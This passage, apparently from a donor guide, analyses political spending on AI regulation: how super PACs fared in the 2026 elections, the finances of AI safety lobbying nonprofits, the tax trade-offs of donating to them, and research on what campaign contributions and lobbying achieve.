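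Both results can be true. The exit pollsters raised the subject themselves, and voters could call several issues major. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that more people gave other reasons, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about her electricity bill gave the same answer as one who feared losing control of AI. Donors therefore cannot infer support for audits of frontier models from the 56 per cent.

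### Candidates, backlash and the spending itself

Some of the candidates whom tech money opposed were unusually strong. Sherrod Brown, who beat Husted, had already represented Ohio in the Senate. Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor of Illinois, won the Democratic nomination for the Senate even though Fairshake spent more than $10 million trying to stop her. White wrote afterwards that it was unclear whether voters had turned against the money or the super PAC had picked a strong opponent.

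Industry money itself became an issue in the Illinois primaries, although most of the advertisements there attacked President Trump and rarely mentioned crypto or AI, according to Fortune (2026). In South Carolina, Annie Andrews ran advertisements that called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline", presented her as Trump's puppet and said she neglected the cost of living. The result does not show which of these attacks worked. Leading the Future's support did not prevent Moskowitz from winning in Florida.

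The money that safety-aligned groups spent in November could probably have decided only very close races. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout. If each vote cost $300 to $700, the range Eric Neyman used for the Bores primary, that would have won 900 to 2,000 votes, or at most about one percentage point in a district where 200,000 people vote. At $2,500 per vote, the guess for close general elections, it would have won about 245 votes. Chris Larsen's super PAC spent $977,000 on Rutinel, which may have mattered more because it went to a primary, where votes are probably cheaper.

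A fair test would compare the seats where a group spent money with similar seats where it didn't. A researcher could match each of Tomorrow Together's four House targets with several Republican incumbents who had the same Cook rating before the spending began, similar results in 2024 and equally well-funded opponents. If the four targets swung nine points towards the Democrats and the matched seats swung eight, the spending might account for about one point, but with only four targets, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

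A super PAC could measure the effect of its spending much better by listing 40 similar races and choosing at random which 20 to enter, but few donors would accept leaving a promising race to chance. For larger advertising campaigns, it would also work to compare neighbouring television markets, as researchers have done for past elections. White's and Gage's November tallies use neither method, so they show who won but not what would have happened without the money.

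### Whether legislators are still afraid

Super PACs also spend money to frighten other legislators, and in 2024 this seemed to work for Fairshake. Besides attacking Katie Porter, it spent $40 million against Brown and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman, and all three lost. The Argument concludes that this probably made many other candidates hesitate to propose crypto regulation. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

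Brown's return to the Senate undermines that boast, and White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to be scared. They may still have some, because Brown overcame $64 million in opposition spending as a well-known former senator in an exceptionally good year for his party. A first-term member who expects a normal year in 2028 could reasonably conclude that she would lose if she faced the same spending.

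There is little evidence that legislators feared AI money in particular, and most of it is second-hand, like the warnings from advisers that Neyman had heard about by April. There are stronger signs that the threat has weakened. After the Bores primary, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the super PAC was unlikely to run another such attack campaign, according to a news story that Encode reposted. The super PAC then reported no new donations for the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

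Public First called the November results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, and its leader, Brad Carson, said, "We showed our might." Leading the Future said it was committed to several election cycles and that 2028 would show "who actually cares."

Leading the Future also argues that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, which is true of most bills. With 56 seats, Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and Trump could still veto the result. Democrats would also need to stay united. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) doubt that they will in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, because many different types of Democrat won and they agree on little. The defeat of Public First's Republicans is therefore a setback for donors who want a federal law, even though Democrats gained seats overall.

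The three leading AI proposals in Congress in early December would leave stronger state laws in place, a change from its approach before the election. That could mean members are less afraid of the industry, but Democratic sponsors also had reason to be bolder once their party had won both chambers. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and it has just one.

Fear of super PAC spending is easier to measure among members who served both before and after the election, since their seats did not change hands. If those who avoided AI safety bills in 2025 and 2026 begin to sponsor them in the Congress that starts in January 2027, the threat of that spending probably deters them less than it did. The clearest evidence would come from Republicans in competitive seats, who have the most to lose from an attack and little to gain from pleasing the new majority.

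## Gifts to 501(c)(4) lobbying groups

Super PACs can help elect members of Congress, who then choose which AI bills to sponsor and what to put in them. Technology companies pay hundreds of lobbyists to advise members on these choices. Much of the lobbying for stricter AI rules comes from a few small 501(c)(4) nonprofits. Two of the best known, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, each spent about $2.5 million in 2024.

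### What a donation pays for

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress from 2023 until it ran out of money in 2025. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe (2025), described this work in unusual detail in a funding appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had reason to present the results favorably, but many of his figures are simple counts.

CAIP's lobbyists held half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the congressional staff who handle AI. Many of these staffers had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. The group held 406 meetings in under two years. It had about six employees on average, each costing about $160,000 a year, so it probably spent around $1.9 million, or $4,700 per meeting. That money also paid for 20 events and 14 research papers, so each meeting cost less than that.

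Lobbyists also help write bills. CAIP drafted a model law under which private auditors would check the most advanced AI models and a small government office could block any model whose audit it found inadequate. Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their own bills, but none of those bills passed. CAIP was also the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a 2024 bill to help sellers of synthetic DNA check who their customers are. Green-Lowe argues that when nobody endorses such a bill, members of Congress conclude that experts do not think the risk is important.

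Lobbying groups also organise voters, because members of Congress pay attention to their constituents. In February 2025 CAIP brought teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks to staff. Letter campaigns cost much less. Anyone can use Design It For Us' *Tell Congress* to send congressional leaders a letter asking for safety standards, embedded auditors and a regulator that can block dangerous models.

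Some groups publish scorecards of legislators' votes or question candidates before an election. CAIP sent candidates a survey and endorsed two of them. One of the two, Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, later questioned AI companies' chief executives about their security commitments in language similar to the survey's.

These groups may also do some electoral work, but ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund both told the IRS that they did none in 2024. ARI now also runs a small PAC, which started the year with about $19,500, according to its June 2026 filing.

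ARI's 2024 tax return, which Siviq republishes on its site of nonprofit tax data, gives a good idea of where a donation goes. If ARI had divided a $10,000 gift in the same way as its whole budget, the result would have been:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Advocacy and lobbying | $5,250 |
| Policy research | $2,090 |
| Communications and coalition work | $690 |
| Management | $1,530 |
| Fundraising | $430 |

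Most of this money pays for experienced people. ARI paid two outside firms $467,500 to lobby and also had lobbyists on staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) named two of them in its lobbying report for the third quarter of 2024: Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam, a former chief economist of a Senate committee. Calidas received $463,000 in pay and benefits that year. ARI spent only $6,197 on advertising, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $164.

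### The groups and their finances

Brad Carson, who also runs Public First, founded ARI in late 2023 with the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. The group covers present harms and national security as well as emerging risks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund concentrates on what it calls "societal-scale risks". The table sets their 2024 tax returns, both from Siviq, beside CAIP's position in May 2025:

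| | ARI | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | CAIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $2.6 million | $2.4 million | $1.6 million (budget) |
| Donations | $5.2 million | $3.5 million | Down by more than half |
| Employees | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Lobbying | $467,500 to outside firms | $501,237 to outside firms | Two lobbyists on staff |
| Cash | $265,000 | $1.9 million | $150,000 |
| Months the cash would last | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.1 |

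ARI had less cash than its donation total suggests because donors still owed it $3.1 million at the end of the year. The Coefficient Giving Action Fund gave about $2.9 million, more than half of the year's donations. If the fund stopped giving, ARI would need about 580 gifts of $5,000 to replace that money.

ARI raised more in 2024 than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which *Stop donating to AI safety research* treats as the largest safety-aligned 501(c)(4). ARI also reported spending $230,000 on lobbying in a single quarter, and Legis1 reports that it was adding another outside firm and two first-time federal lobbyists.

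Encode, which began as a student movement, is a 501(c)(4) that works in Washington and the states. In 2025 it was still looking for funding, but it needed small gifts less than some other groups did because it had recently received a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology.

PauseAI US wants a global treaty that would ban the development of AI more capable than humans until people know how to control it. It has more than 15 local groups and has held over 100 meetings with policymakers. It is a charity, so donors who support a ban can deduct their gifts, unlike gifts to a 501(c)(4), but the law limits how much it can lobby. Green-Lowe warns that when CAIP raised a ban or pause with congressional staff, the meeting usually ended quickly, whereas staff invited CAIP back when it raised mandatory audits. That was in 2025, before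 leaders of AI companies began calling for a slowdown.

The Secure AI Project works mainly on state bills. In 2025 it was seeking money for the next two years and especially wanted individual donors, even small ones, because they would show broad support. CAIP had found that congressional offices asked which part of the public it represented, a question that a group with 2,000 small donors can answer more convincingly than one with two large donors.

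Humans in Control and the Alliance for Secure AI were among several newer groups that signed the September 2026 letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation and others sent to Senate leaders. The Alliance's head, Brendan Steinhauser, also runs Alliance for Secure AI Action. When two organisations have paired names like these, one is usually a charity and the other a 501(c)(4), so donors should check which one is asking for money. They should also check which ControlAI organisation is asking, because the campaign group started in Britain and gifts to foreign nonprofits are generally not deductible either.

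### Comparison with industry lobbying

Eleven large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Between April and June, six of the companies paid for 324 lobbyists, and Meta spent about $66,000 a day. A year earlier, Encode AI (2025) reported $50,000 of lobbying for one quarter.

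Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta's lobbying spending stayed at about $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. In 2024 Meta spent $24 million, about 25 times what ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund together paid outside lobbyists. The gap in spending on AI lobbying is smaller, because the two groups' figure excludes their own staff and Meta also lobbies on children's safety, privacy and many other issues. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than a quarter of federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, but many of them also worked on other issues.

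Estimates of AI developers' own lobbying spending differ. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 per cent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have counted fees paid to outside lobbying firms twice by adding those firms' reports to the companies' own totals, which normally include the fees already.

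Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, on subjects that included AI safety standards and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That is about three-quarters of what ARI spent on everything in 2024. Steinhauser's statement to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability" is therefore too strong. But Anthropic's lobbyists work for Anthropic, so donors cannot count on them to support rules the company does not want.

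### SB 1047 in 2024

In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill by helping to write it and organising support. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill. The Action Fund's budget grew from $139,000 in 2023 to $2.4 million in 2024, and it paid nearly $1 million of that to lobbyists and lawyers. Its tax return does not separate spending on SB 1047 from spending on federal work.

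The bill passed both houses despite opposition from large AI companies and investors, but Governor Newsom vetoed it after members of California's congressional delegation pressed him to. Green-Lowe thinks the campaign got as far as it did partly because it brought in Hollywood actors who feared that AI would replace them.

The sponsors deserve a lot of credit for SB 1047's progress through the legislature, since their job was to draft it and organise support. They also deserve some credit for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He had responded to the fight over the earlier bill by asking a panel of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on its report for SB 53. But SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut their models down, so the sponsors got a considerably weaker law than they had asked for.

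The campaign also trained people. Nathan Calvin worked on it as the Action Fund's senior policy counsel and is now Encode's general counsel.

### The Senate's vote on state AI laws in July 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, H.R. 1, that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Safety groups lobbied against the provision, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Encode reported spending $50,000 on lobbying from April to June and listed two of its staff as lobbying on H.R. 1, though the total also covered work on defence and on sexual images posted without consent. According to Longterm Wiki, ARI helped organise a letter against the provision from 260 state lawmakers in all 50 states, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats.

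The Senate was more divided than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Days earlier, Senate Republicans had been negotiating a shorter ban. That compromise collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, withdrew her support. A few Republicans decided the outcome by changing their positions. Once the provision was going to fail, few senators had any reason to be seen voting for it.

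The safety groups had powerful allies in influencing those Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the ban, as did 40 state attorneys general, child safety organisations and much of the music industry. A governor can reach her state's senators more easily than Encode can. The safety groups' best claim to credit is the letter from state lawmakers, because it showed Republican senators that legislators in their own party objected. Even so, the ban would probably have failed without the safety groups' efforts.

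Their contribution could still have been worth the money. If $500,000 of lobbying raised the chance of defeating the ban by only two percentage points, each point cost $250,000. That is more than the $85,000 to $105,000 per point that Eric Neyman estimated for a single House primary, but a ten-year ban on state AI laws would have mattered much more than one seat. However, the two-point figure is only an illustration, and the push for preemption soon resumed.

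### The RAISE Act

The Secure AI Project worked closely with Alex Bores and state Senator Andrew Gounardes, the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed a strong version in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed its ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The groups probably deserve more credit for this bill than for the Senate vote, because few other organisations were helping to write it. They gained less from it, since most large developers already had to meet similar requirements in California. But the industry will find it harder to dismiss the requirements as peculiar to California now that a second large state has adopted them, and Illinois had another law to build on.

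Encode and the Secure AI Project have since done the same in Republican-led states. They hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. The Secure AI Project told the newspaper that much of the interest came from elected officials who had approached it.

### How the Center for AI Policy ran out of money

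CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Raising money was easy at first. Green-Lowe recalls that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. He also recalls that he needed about 80 hours to recruit an employee but one hour to raise the money for their salary. He expanded the staff to ten by January 2025.

Funding for the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) then fell by more than half. Green-Lowe asked Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and several others for money, without success. By May, CAIP had $150,000 left and costs of $133,000 a month. Green-Lowe appealed to individuals, but would have needed 160 gifts of $10,000 to cover one year. CAIP closed soon afterwards, as the fight over state AI laws was reaching the Senate. Its *AI Policy Weekly #77* lists the projects staff had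 hurried to finish in their last normal week.

Green-Lowe blames a bias towards research. He estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and that grantmaking teams employ four people with academic backgrounds for every one who knows advocacy. He thinks the field already has a dozen good policy ideas that nobody is turning into bills. He also complains that the large funders have no written criteria, so an applicant cannot know how many meetings or amended bills funders expect from a $2 million grant.

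No large funder appears to have published a full reply. According to Green-Lowe, those who turned him down offered no specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to promote AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money. People familiar with the funding have since pointed to CAIP's own mistakes, mainly hiring too quickly and putting people in jobs that did not suit them. Two founding members left early.

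Grantmakers also have a more general reason for caution. A poor research paper usually wastes only the money spent on it, but a clumsy lobbyist can make an issue partisan or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals. This risk justifies choosing lobbying groups more carefully than research projects, but does not clearly justify funding so few of them. Someone familiar with AI safety funding guessed in 2025 that about 2.5 per cent of it, perhaps $20 million a year, went to direct advocacy.

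CAIP's main proposal has gained support since the group ran out of money. In 2025 Green-Lowe described binding requirements for AI developers as "at the very edge" of what Congress would discuss. By December 2026 all three leading proposals would let the government block dangerous models. CAIP can take little credit for that, since it had been closed for well over a year and there had been AI incidents and an election in the meantime. But its staff and contacts would have been useful to the sponsors, and a new group would need years to replace them.

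A group that depends on two or three funders can lose most of its income in a single year without ever learning why, and a $5,000 gift achieves very little if the group closes a month later. Before giving, a donor can ask how many months of spending the group's cash would cover and how much of its income came from its largest donor.

### What $10,000 of income buys

Suppose a donor sets aside $10,000 of her salary before tax. If she pays a marginal rate of 32 per cent and her other charitable gifts already exceed the new threshold for deductions, she can give the whole $10,000 to a charity. If she chooses a 501(c)(4) instead, she owes $3,200 in tax and can give only $6,800, so a charity would receive 1.47 times as much.

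The difference varies a good deal between donors. These figures count only federal income tax under the 2026 rules:

| Donor | Charity receives | 501(c)(4) receives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% rate, other gifts exceed the threshold | $10,000 | $6,800 | 1.47 |
| 32% rate, income of $250,000, no other gifts | $9,412 | $6,800 | 1.38 |
| 37% rate, other gifts exceed the threshold | $9,692 | $6,300 | 1.54 |
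| 24% rate, single, does not itemise | $7,840 | $7,600 | 1.03 |

The last donor takes the standard deduction and may deduct only $1,000 of gifts to charity, so she loses almost no tax benefit by giving to a lobbying group instead. Employer matching can matter more than taxes. Many companies match gifts to charities but not to 501(c)(4)s, and a full match would raise the first donor's charitable gift to $20,000, nearly three times what the lobbying group would get.

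With either kind of group, a donor can avoid capital gains tax by giving shares that have risen in value. A donor can also keep the deduction by giving to a lobbying group's sister charity. ARI's sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, took in $4.6 million in 2024 and spent only $954,000, according to Siviq. It ended the year with $3.7 million in net assets, while ARI had little cash and was waiting for donors to pay what they had promised. If the two are still in similar positions, a deductible gift to the charity would mostly add to its reserves, and giving $6,800 to ARI for lobbying could easily achieve more than giving $10,000 for research.

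## Evidence on what contributions and lobbying buy from lawmakers

Donors and lobbying groups may want a member of Congress to meet with them, vote their way, or change the wording of a bill. There is good evidence that donors get to meet more senior people, but most studies find that contributions have little effect on votes. Few researchers have measured the effect on the wording of bills, though lobbyists put much of their effort into changing it.

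### Meetings

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, ran an experiment with the liberal campaign group CREDO Action. In the summer of 2013, CREDO was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked 191 House members, all from one party, to meet about a dozen CREDO members who lived nearby and had given to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into small groups of similar ones and randomly picked one from each. CREDO called the visitors donors in its emails to those 64 offices and constituents in its emails to the other 127.

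| Most senior person offered | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" barely changed whether the visitors got a meeting, but it made them much more likely to be offered one with the member or the chief of staff. The percentages are based on small numbers, with eight offices in the donor group offering a meeting at that level, compared with three in the larger constituent group. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide, though the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger. Taken at face value, the difference is one extra meeting at that level for every ten requests.

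The emails gave no names or amounts, and did not claim that the visitors had given to that member. Kalla and Broockman suggest that offices may hope for a future gift, want to stop a donor from helping an opponent, or assume that donors know more about the subject. The experiment cannot show whether better meetings change policy. Only nine members later cosponsored the bill, in equal proportions from the two groups, and Congress never voted on it.

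In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found no advantage for donors who sent public records requests to city governments in five states. The two results are compatible because the law requires cities to answer such requests, while members of Congress can decline any meeting.

CREDO's campaign resembles AI safety lobbying more closely than most cases researchers have studied, because CREDO sought a safety rule rather than a favour for itself. The Center for AI Policy held 406 meetings with congressional staff, which shows that small groups can get meetings. Supporters who live in a lawmaker's district and have given to campaigns might help such a group reach the lawmaker's chief of staff. Offering a contribution in return for official action is bribery.

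### Votes and other decisions

The federal government spends more than $6 trillion a year, while all campaign spending in a recent two-year election cycle was about $22 billion, according to Battaglini and colleagues. If contributions could steer even a small part of the federal budget, companies and their executives should give far more. *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) estimated that the average top manager in a sample of large companies gave about $7,500 in 1997–98, when the law allowed $25,000.

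Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that contributions buy little policy and that most people give in order to take part in politics. Only one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. Simple comparisons between legislators can mislead because a trade union, for example, gives to legislators who would vote with it anyway. Once Ansolabehere and colleagues accounted for such differences among legislators and among their constituents, they found little relationship between money and votes.

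Another explanation is that a group can influence a legislator without giving her anything if she fears it will fund her opponent. Leading the Future tried to create that fear. Studies of contributions cannot detect this kind of influence because no contribution takes place. Long relationships may also matter more than single gifts. Battaglini and colleagues found that after a major donor died, the legislators that donor had supported voted more often with their party and sponsored bills on fewer subjects.

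Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020) used share prices to test whether companies gain valuable favours from the candidates they fund. Their study, *Quid Pro Quo?*, which they describe in a brief for the Cato Institute, covers nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades. It concentrates on very close races in which a company had given to only one candidate. Luck largely decides who wins such races, so companies whose candidate barely won should otherwise resemble those whose candidate barely lost. If winners rewarded their donors with valuable favours, the first group's shares should have done better, but they did not. A second test, based on betting odds during Senate campaigns, gave nearly the same result.

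Corporate contributions may still be profitable. Fowler and colleagues can rule out only gains above 0.3 per cent of a company's value, which is $30 million for a company worth $10 billion. A corporate PAC can normally give a candidate no more than $10,000 over a primary and a general election, so a gain much too small to detect could repay the contribution many times over.

*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) found much larger gains, 1.7 to 6.8 per cent of a company's value, in close special elections. Such elections are rare, so the larger study deserves more weight. Investors also seem to think contributions earn companies little. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* reports that rulings affecting hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving had no apparent effect on share prices.

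Contributions seem to buy more when officials have wide discretion and few people are watching. *Power Play* (Van Orden, 2023) studied state regulators, who decide the rate of profit an electric utility may earn. In states that began letting utilities give to campaigns, regulators set that rate 0.4 percentage points higher than in other states. The higher rate was worth about $4 million a year to each utility, which had increased its contributions by $45,000 a year.

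### Lobbying and the wording of bills

A single definition can determine what an AI bill does. For example, the broad definition of "development" in the draft Great American AI Act put all three frontier laws at risk.

Lobbyists can affect details like this without changing a legislator's mind. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying information, political intelligence and labour that their offices lack. The public radio station WFDD reports that lobbyists probably have their greatest impact while members are drafting a bill, months before a floor vote. Votes are public, but outsiders seldom know who suggested a sentence in a bill, so most estimates of what lobbying achieves concern whether a proposal passes or how much money a company gains.

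The best-known estimate comes from a 2004 law that let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, calculated that companies that lobbied for the tax break saved more than $220 for each dollar they spent, a return of 22,000 per cent. According to a newspaper report quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%*, 93 companies spent $283 million on lobbying and saved more than $62 billion.

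Dividing one total by the other attributes the whole saving to lobbying, including whatever Congress would have granted anyway. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, instead estimated what companies gained from increasing their lobbying during the two-year period in which the law passed. They found that companies saved about $32 for each extra dollar spent on lobbying, and designed their method so that any error would tend to make the figure too high.

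Even the $32 figure is a poor guide to lobbying in general, because it comes from a successful campaign with an unusual opportunity. The World Trade Organization had ruled against an American export subsidy, and the European Union began imposing tariffs in March 2004 to force its repeal. Repeal would save the Treasury about $50 billion just before an election, and more than fifty multinationals formed a coalition to seek a share of it. The calculation also excludes companies whose campaigns failed that year.

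*Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) covered all American companies with public accounts, rather than a single lobbying success. Companies that spent more on lobbying in one year paid lower tax rates in the next. A 1 per cent increase in lobbying spending appeared to lower the rate by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. That cannot hold for large increases, since a company taxed at 25 per cent would owe nothing after raising its lobbying spending by 16 to 50 per cent. Some companies may also have lobbied more because they already expected a favourable change in the law.

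In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) traced 538 energy proposals, including those that failed, through the Congress of 2007–08, following each one even if it moved between bills. For example, a tax credit for solar power began in an energy bill that failed, then became law as part of the bank bailout. Of the 538 proposals, 45 (8.4 per cent) became law, and 72 per cent never reached the floor of either chamber.

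Kang had no record of what each group spent on each proposal, so she estimated it using a model of competing coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable interests. On average, their combined lobbying changed a proposal's chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points. A group with no opposition would have had to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 points. The average return on lobbying was still 137 to 152 per cent, because a typical proposal was worth more than $500 million to the group concerned. A 1.2-point change in the chance of gaining $500 million is worth $6 million.

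Her sample also shows how much studying only a successful campaign can inflate the estimated return. If a campaign returns $32 per dollar spent when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, and 8.4 per cent of campaigns succeed, the average return is about $2.70 per dollar.

### Why the richer side often loses

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues studied 98 issues from across the federal government for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They drew lobbying organisations at random from disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue she had worked on. The sample therefore included obscure issues, such as payments to social workers in nursing homes, as well as prominent ones, such as trade with China. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

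The side with more resources won between 45 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on the resource measured. None of the correlations between an organisation's own resources and its success reached 0.10, where 1 is a perfect correlation. One of the best predictors of success was whether a group was defending existing policy. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, 60 per cent of the lobbying campaigns studied failed to change policy.

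Part of the explanation is that rich and poor groups often work together. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually disagree about prices, jointly lobbied for more public money to buy AIDS drugs. The companies paid $5,000 each and the activist groups $500 each, and Congress provided the funding. Telephone companies that wanted to abolish a tax on calls recruited consumer groups to represent their campaign in public, but the campaign failed. A group that sees its opponents gaining ground also has reason to spend more.

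Money may still have some influence despite these results. With only 98 issues, chance could move a win rate by about ten percentage points either way, so the richer side may have had a modest advantage. Existing policy may also reflect what wealthy groups won in earlier decades. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that a small top tier of established groups tends to get what it wants, even though total spending on the two sides of an issue cancels out.

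### What carries over to AI safety donors

The large returns in these studies are private profits. A donor who wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe shares the benefit with everyone, so a return of 140 per cent does not directly apply to her. Kang's study is still useful to her for the cost of changing a policy's chance of enactment, which is at least $2.5 million per percentage point.

At that price, a $5,000 gift to a lobbying group would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of deciding whether a bill passes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's entire 2024 budget would have raised one bill's chance of passing by about one percentage point. Eric Neyman estimated that, on launch day, raising Alex Bores's chance of winning his primary by one percentage point cost $85,000. For a gift to lobbying to do as much good as a gift to Bores that day, passing the law would have to be worth about 30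 times as much as electing him. A donor could reasonably believe that of a federal law with power to block dangerous models, but probably not of a minor reporting rule.

The true price for AI bills could be much higher than Kang's figure, which assumes no opposition, because AI companies would fight many safety bills. It could also be lower, because the figure comes from industries that already spent heavily on lobbying, and a small group's first million dollars may do more than an oil company's hundredth. Kang explains in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* that she measured whether proposals passed and left the study of their wording to future research. A safety group could improve a bill's wording, such as its definition of an audit, without changing the bill's chances of passing.

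The tax holiday and the utility decisions are less relevant to a public fight over AI than to details that get little public attention, such as the budget for government evaluators or the date on which a duty starts. Companies can lobby on those details too, and they have more lobbyists available.

The evidence that contributions rarely change votes suggests that a $7,000 donation is unlikely to win over a lawmaker who opposes AI safety laws. Donors who gave to Bores or Scott Wiener need not worry about this, since both had already written such laws. The evidence is also some reason to worry less about AI executives' direct contributions to other members, but not about the threat of a super PAC attack.

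Baumgartner and colleagues also found that support from committee and subcommittee chairs, or from agency officials of similar rank, helped a lobbying side on three of their four measures of success. Support from the White House or party leaders showed no such link, often because both sides had it. Wiener and Manny Rutinel will arrive in January 2027 as first-term members and are unlikely to chair a full committee for years, while a lobbying group can start working with the new chairs immediately.

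### Defending state laws and passing new ones

The same organisation often wants both to keep the laws in California, New York and Illinois and to pass a federal safety law. The status quo favours the first goal and hinders the second, because federal preemption and a federal safety law both require Congress to act.

The 2009–10 fight over the Waxman-Markey climate bill is probably the closest parallel to a federal AI safety law, because the bill offered a public benefit and was opposed by organised companies that expected to lose money. It would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. In research published by EPIC, a University of Chicago energy institute, Meng and Rode used prediction-market prices to estimate how the bill would affect each company's value, then compared those estimates with the company's lobbying spending. They concluded that lobbying cut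 the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 per cent, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Companies that expected to lose were also more effective at lowering the bill's chances than expected winners were at raising them.

If that pattern holds for AI, developers will get more from a dollar spent opposing the SAFE AI Act than safety groups will get from a dollar spent supporting it. Safety groups would have the same advantage when they oppose preemption. But a donation does not always achieve more when the fight is easier. If preemption has only a 10 per cent chance of passing, lobbying can lower that chance by at most ten percentage points, and other opponents may achieve most of that reduction without the donation.

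The advantage also shrinks when Congress puts preemption into a bill it has to pass, as the House did with the 2025 budget bill. Members who dislike the provision must then remove it or vote against the whole bill. Kang's solar tax credit became law in the same way, so a group that watches only AI bills could miss a preemption provision in another bill. A deal that combines preemption with federal safety rules is harder still for safety groups, which have to decide whether the new rules are worth the state laws they would lose.

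In the 47 states without a frontier AI law, the industry is defending the status quo. Safety groups there will probably lose most of their campaigns, but any law they pass becomes the new status quo, which opponents must then work to change. The companies that won the 2004 tax break already had lobbyists in place when $50 billion suddenly became available. Donors who want a new AI law may likewise have to fund a group through several unsuccessful legislative sessions before it has a chance to pass one.

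## Which gifts become public and which stay anonymous

A donor who gives $1 million to a lobbying nonprofit can usually stay anonymous, even if the nonprofit later gives money to a super PAC. A donor who gives $1 to a candidate through ActBlue cannot. Federal disclosure depends less on the size of a gift than on which organisation receives it first:

| Where the gift goes first | What the public learns about $100 | What the public learns about $5,000 |
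|---|---|---|
| Campaign, PAC or super PAC, by cheque | Usually nothing about the donor | Name, address, occupation, employer |
| Campaign, through ActBlue or WinRed | Name and address | Name, address, occupation, employer |
| 501(c)(4) | Usually nothing about the donor | Usually nothing about the donor |
| 501(c)(4) that funds a super PAC | The nonprofit's name | The nonprofit's name |

### Campaigns, PACs and super PACs

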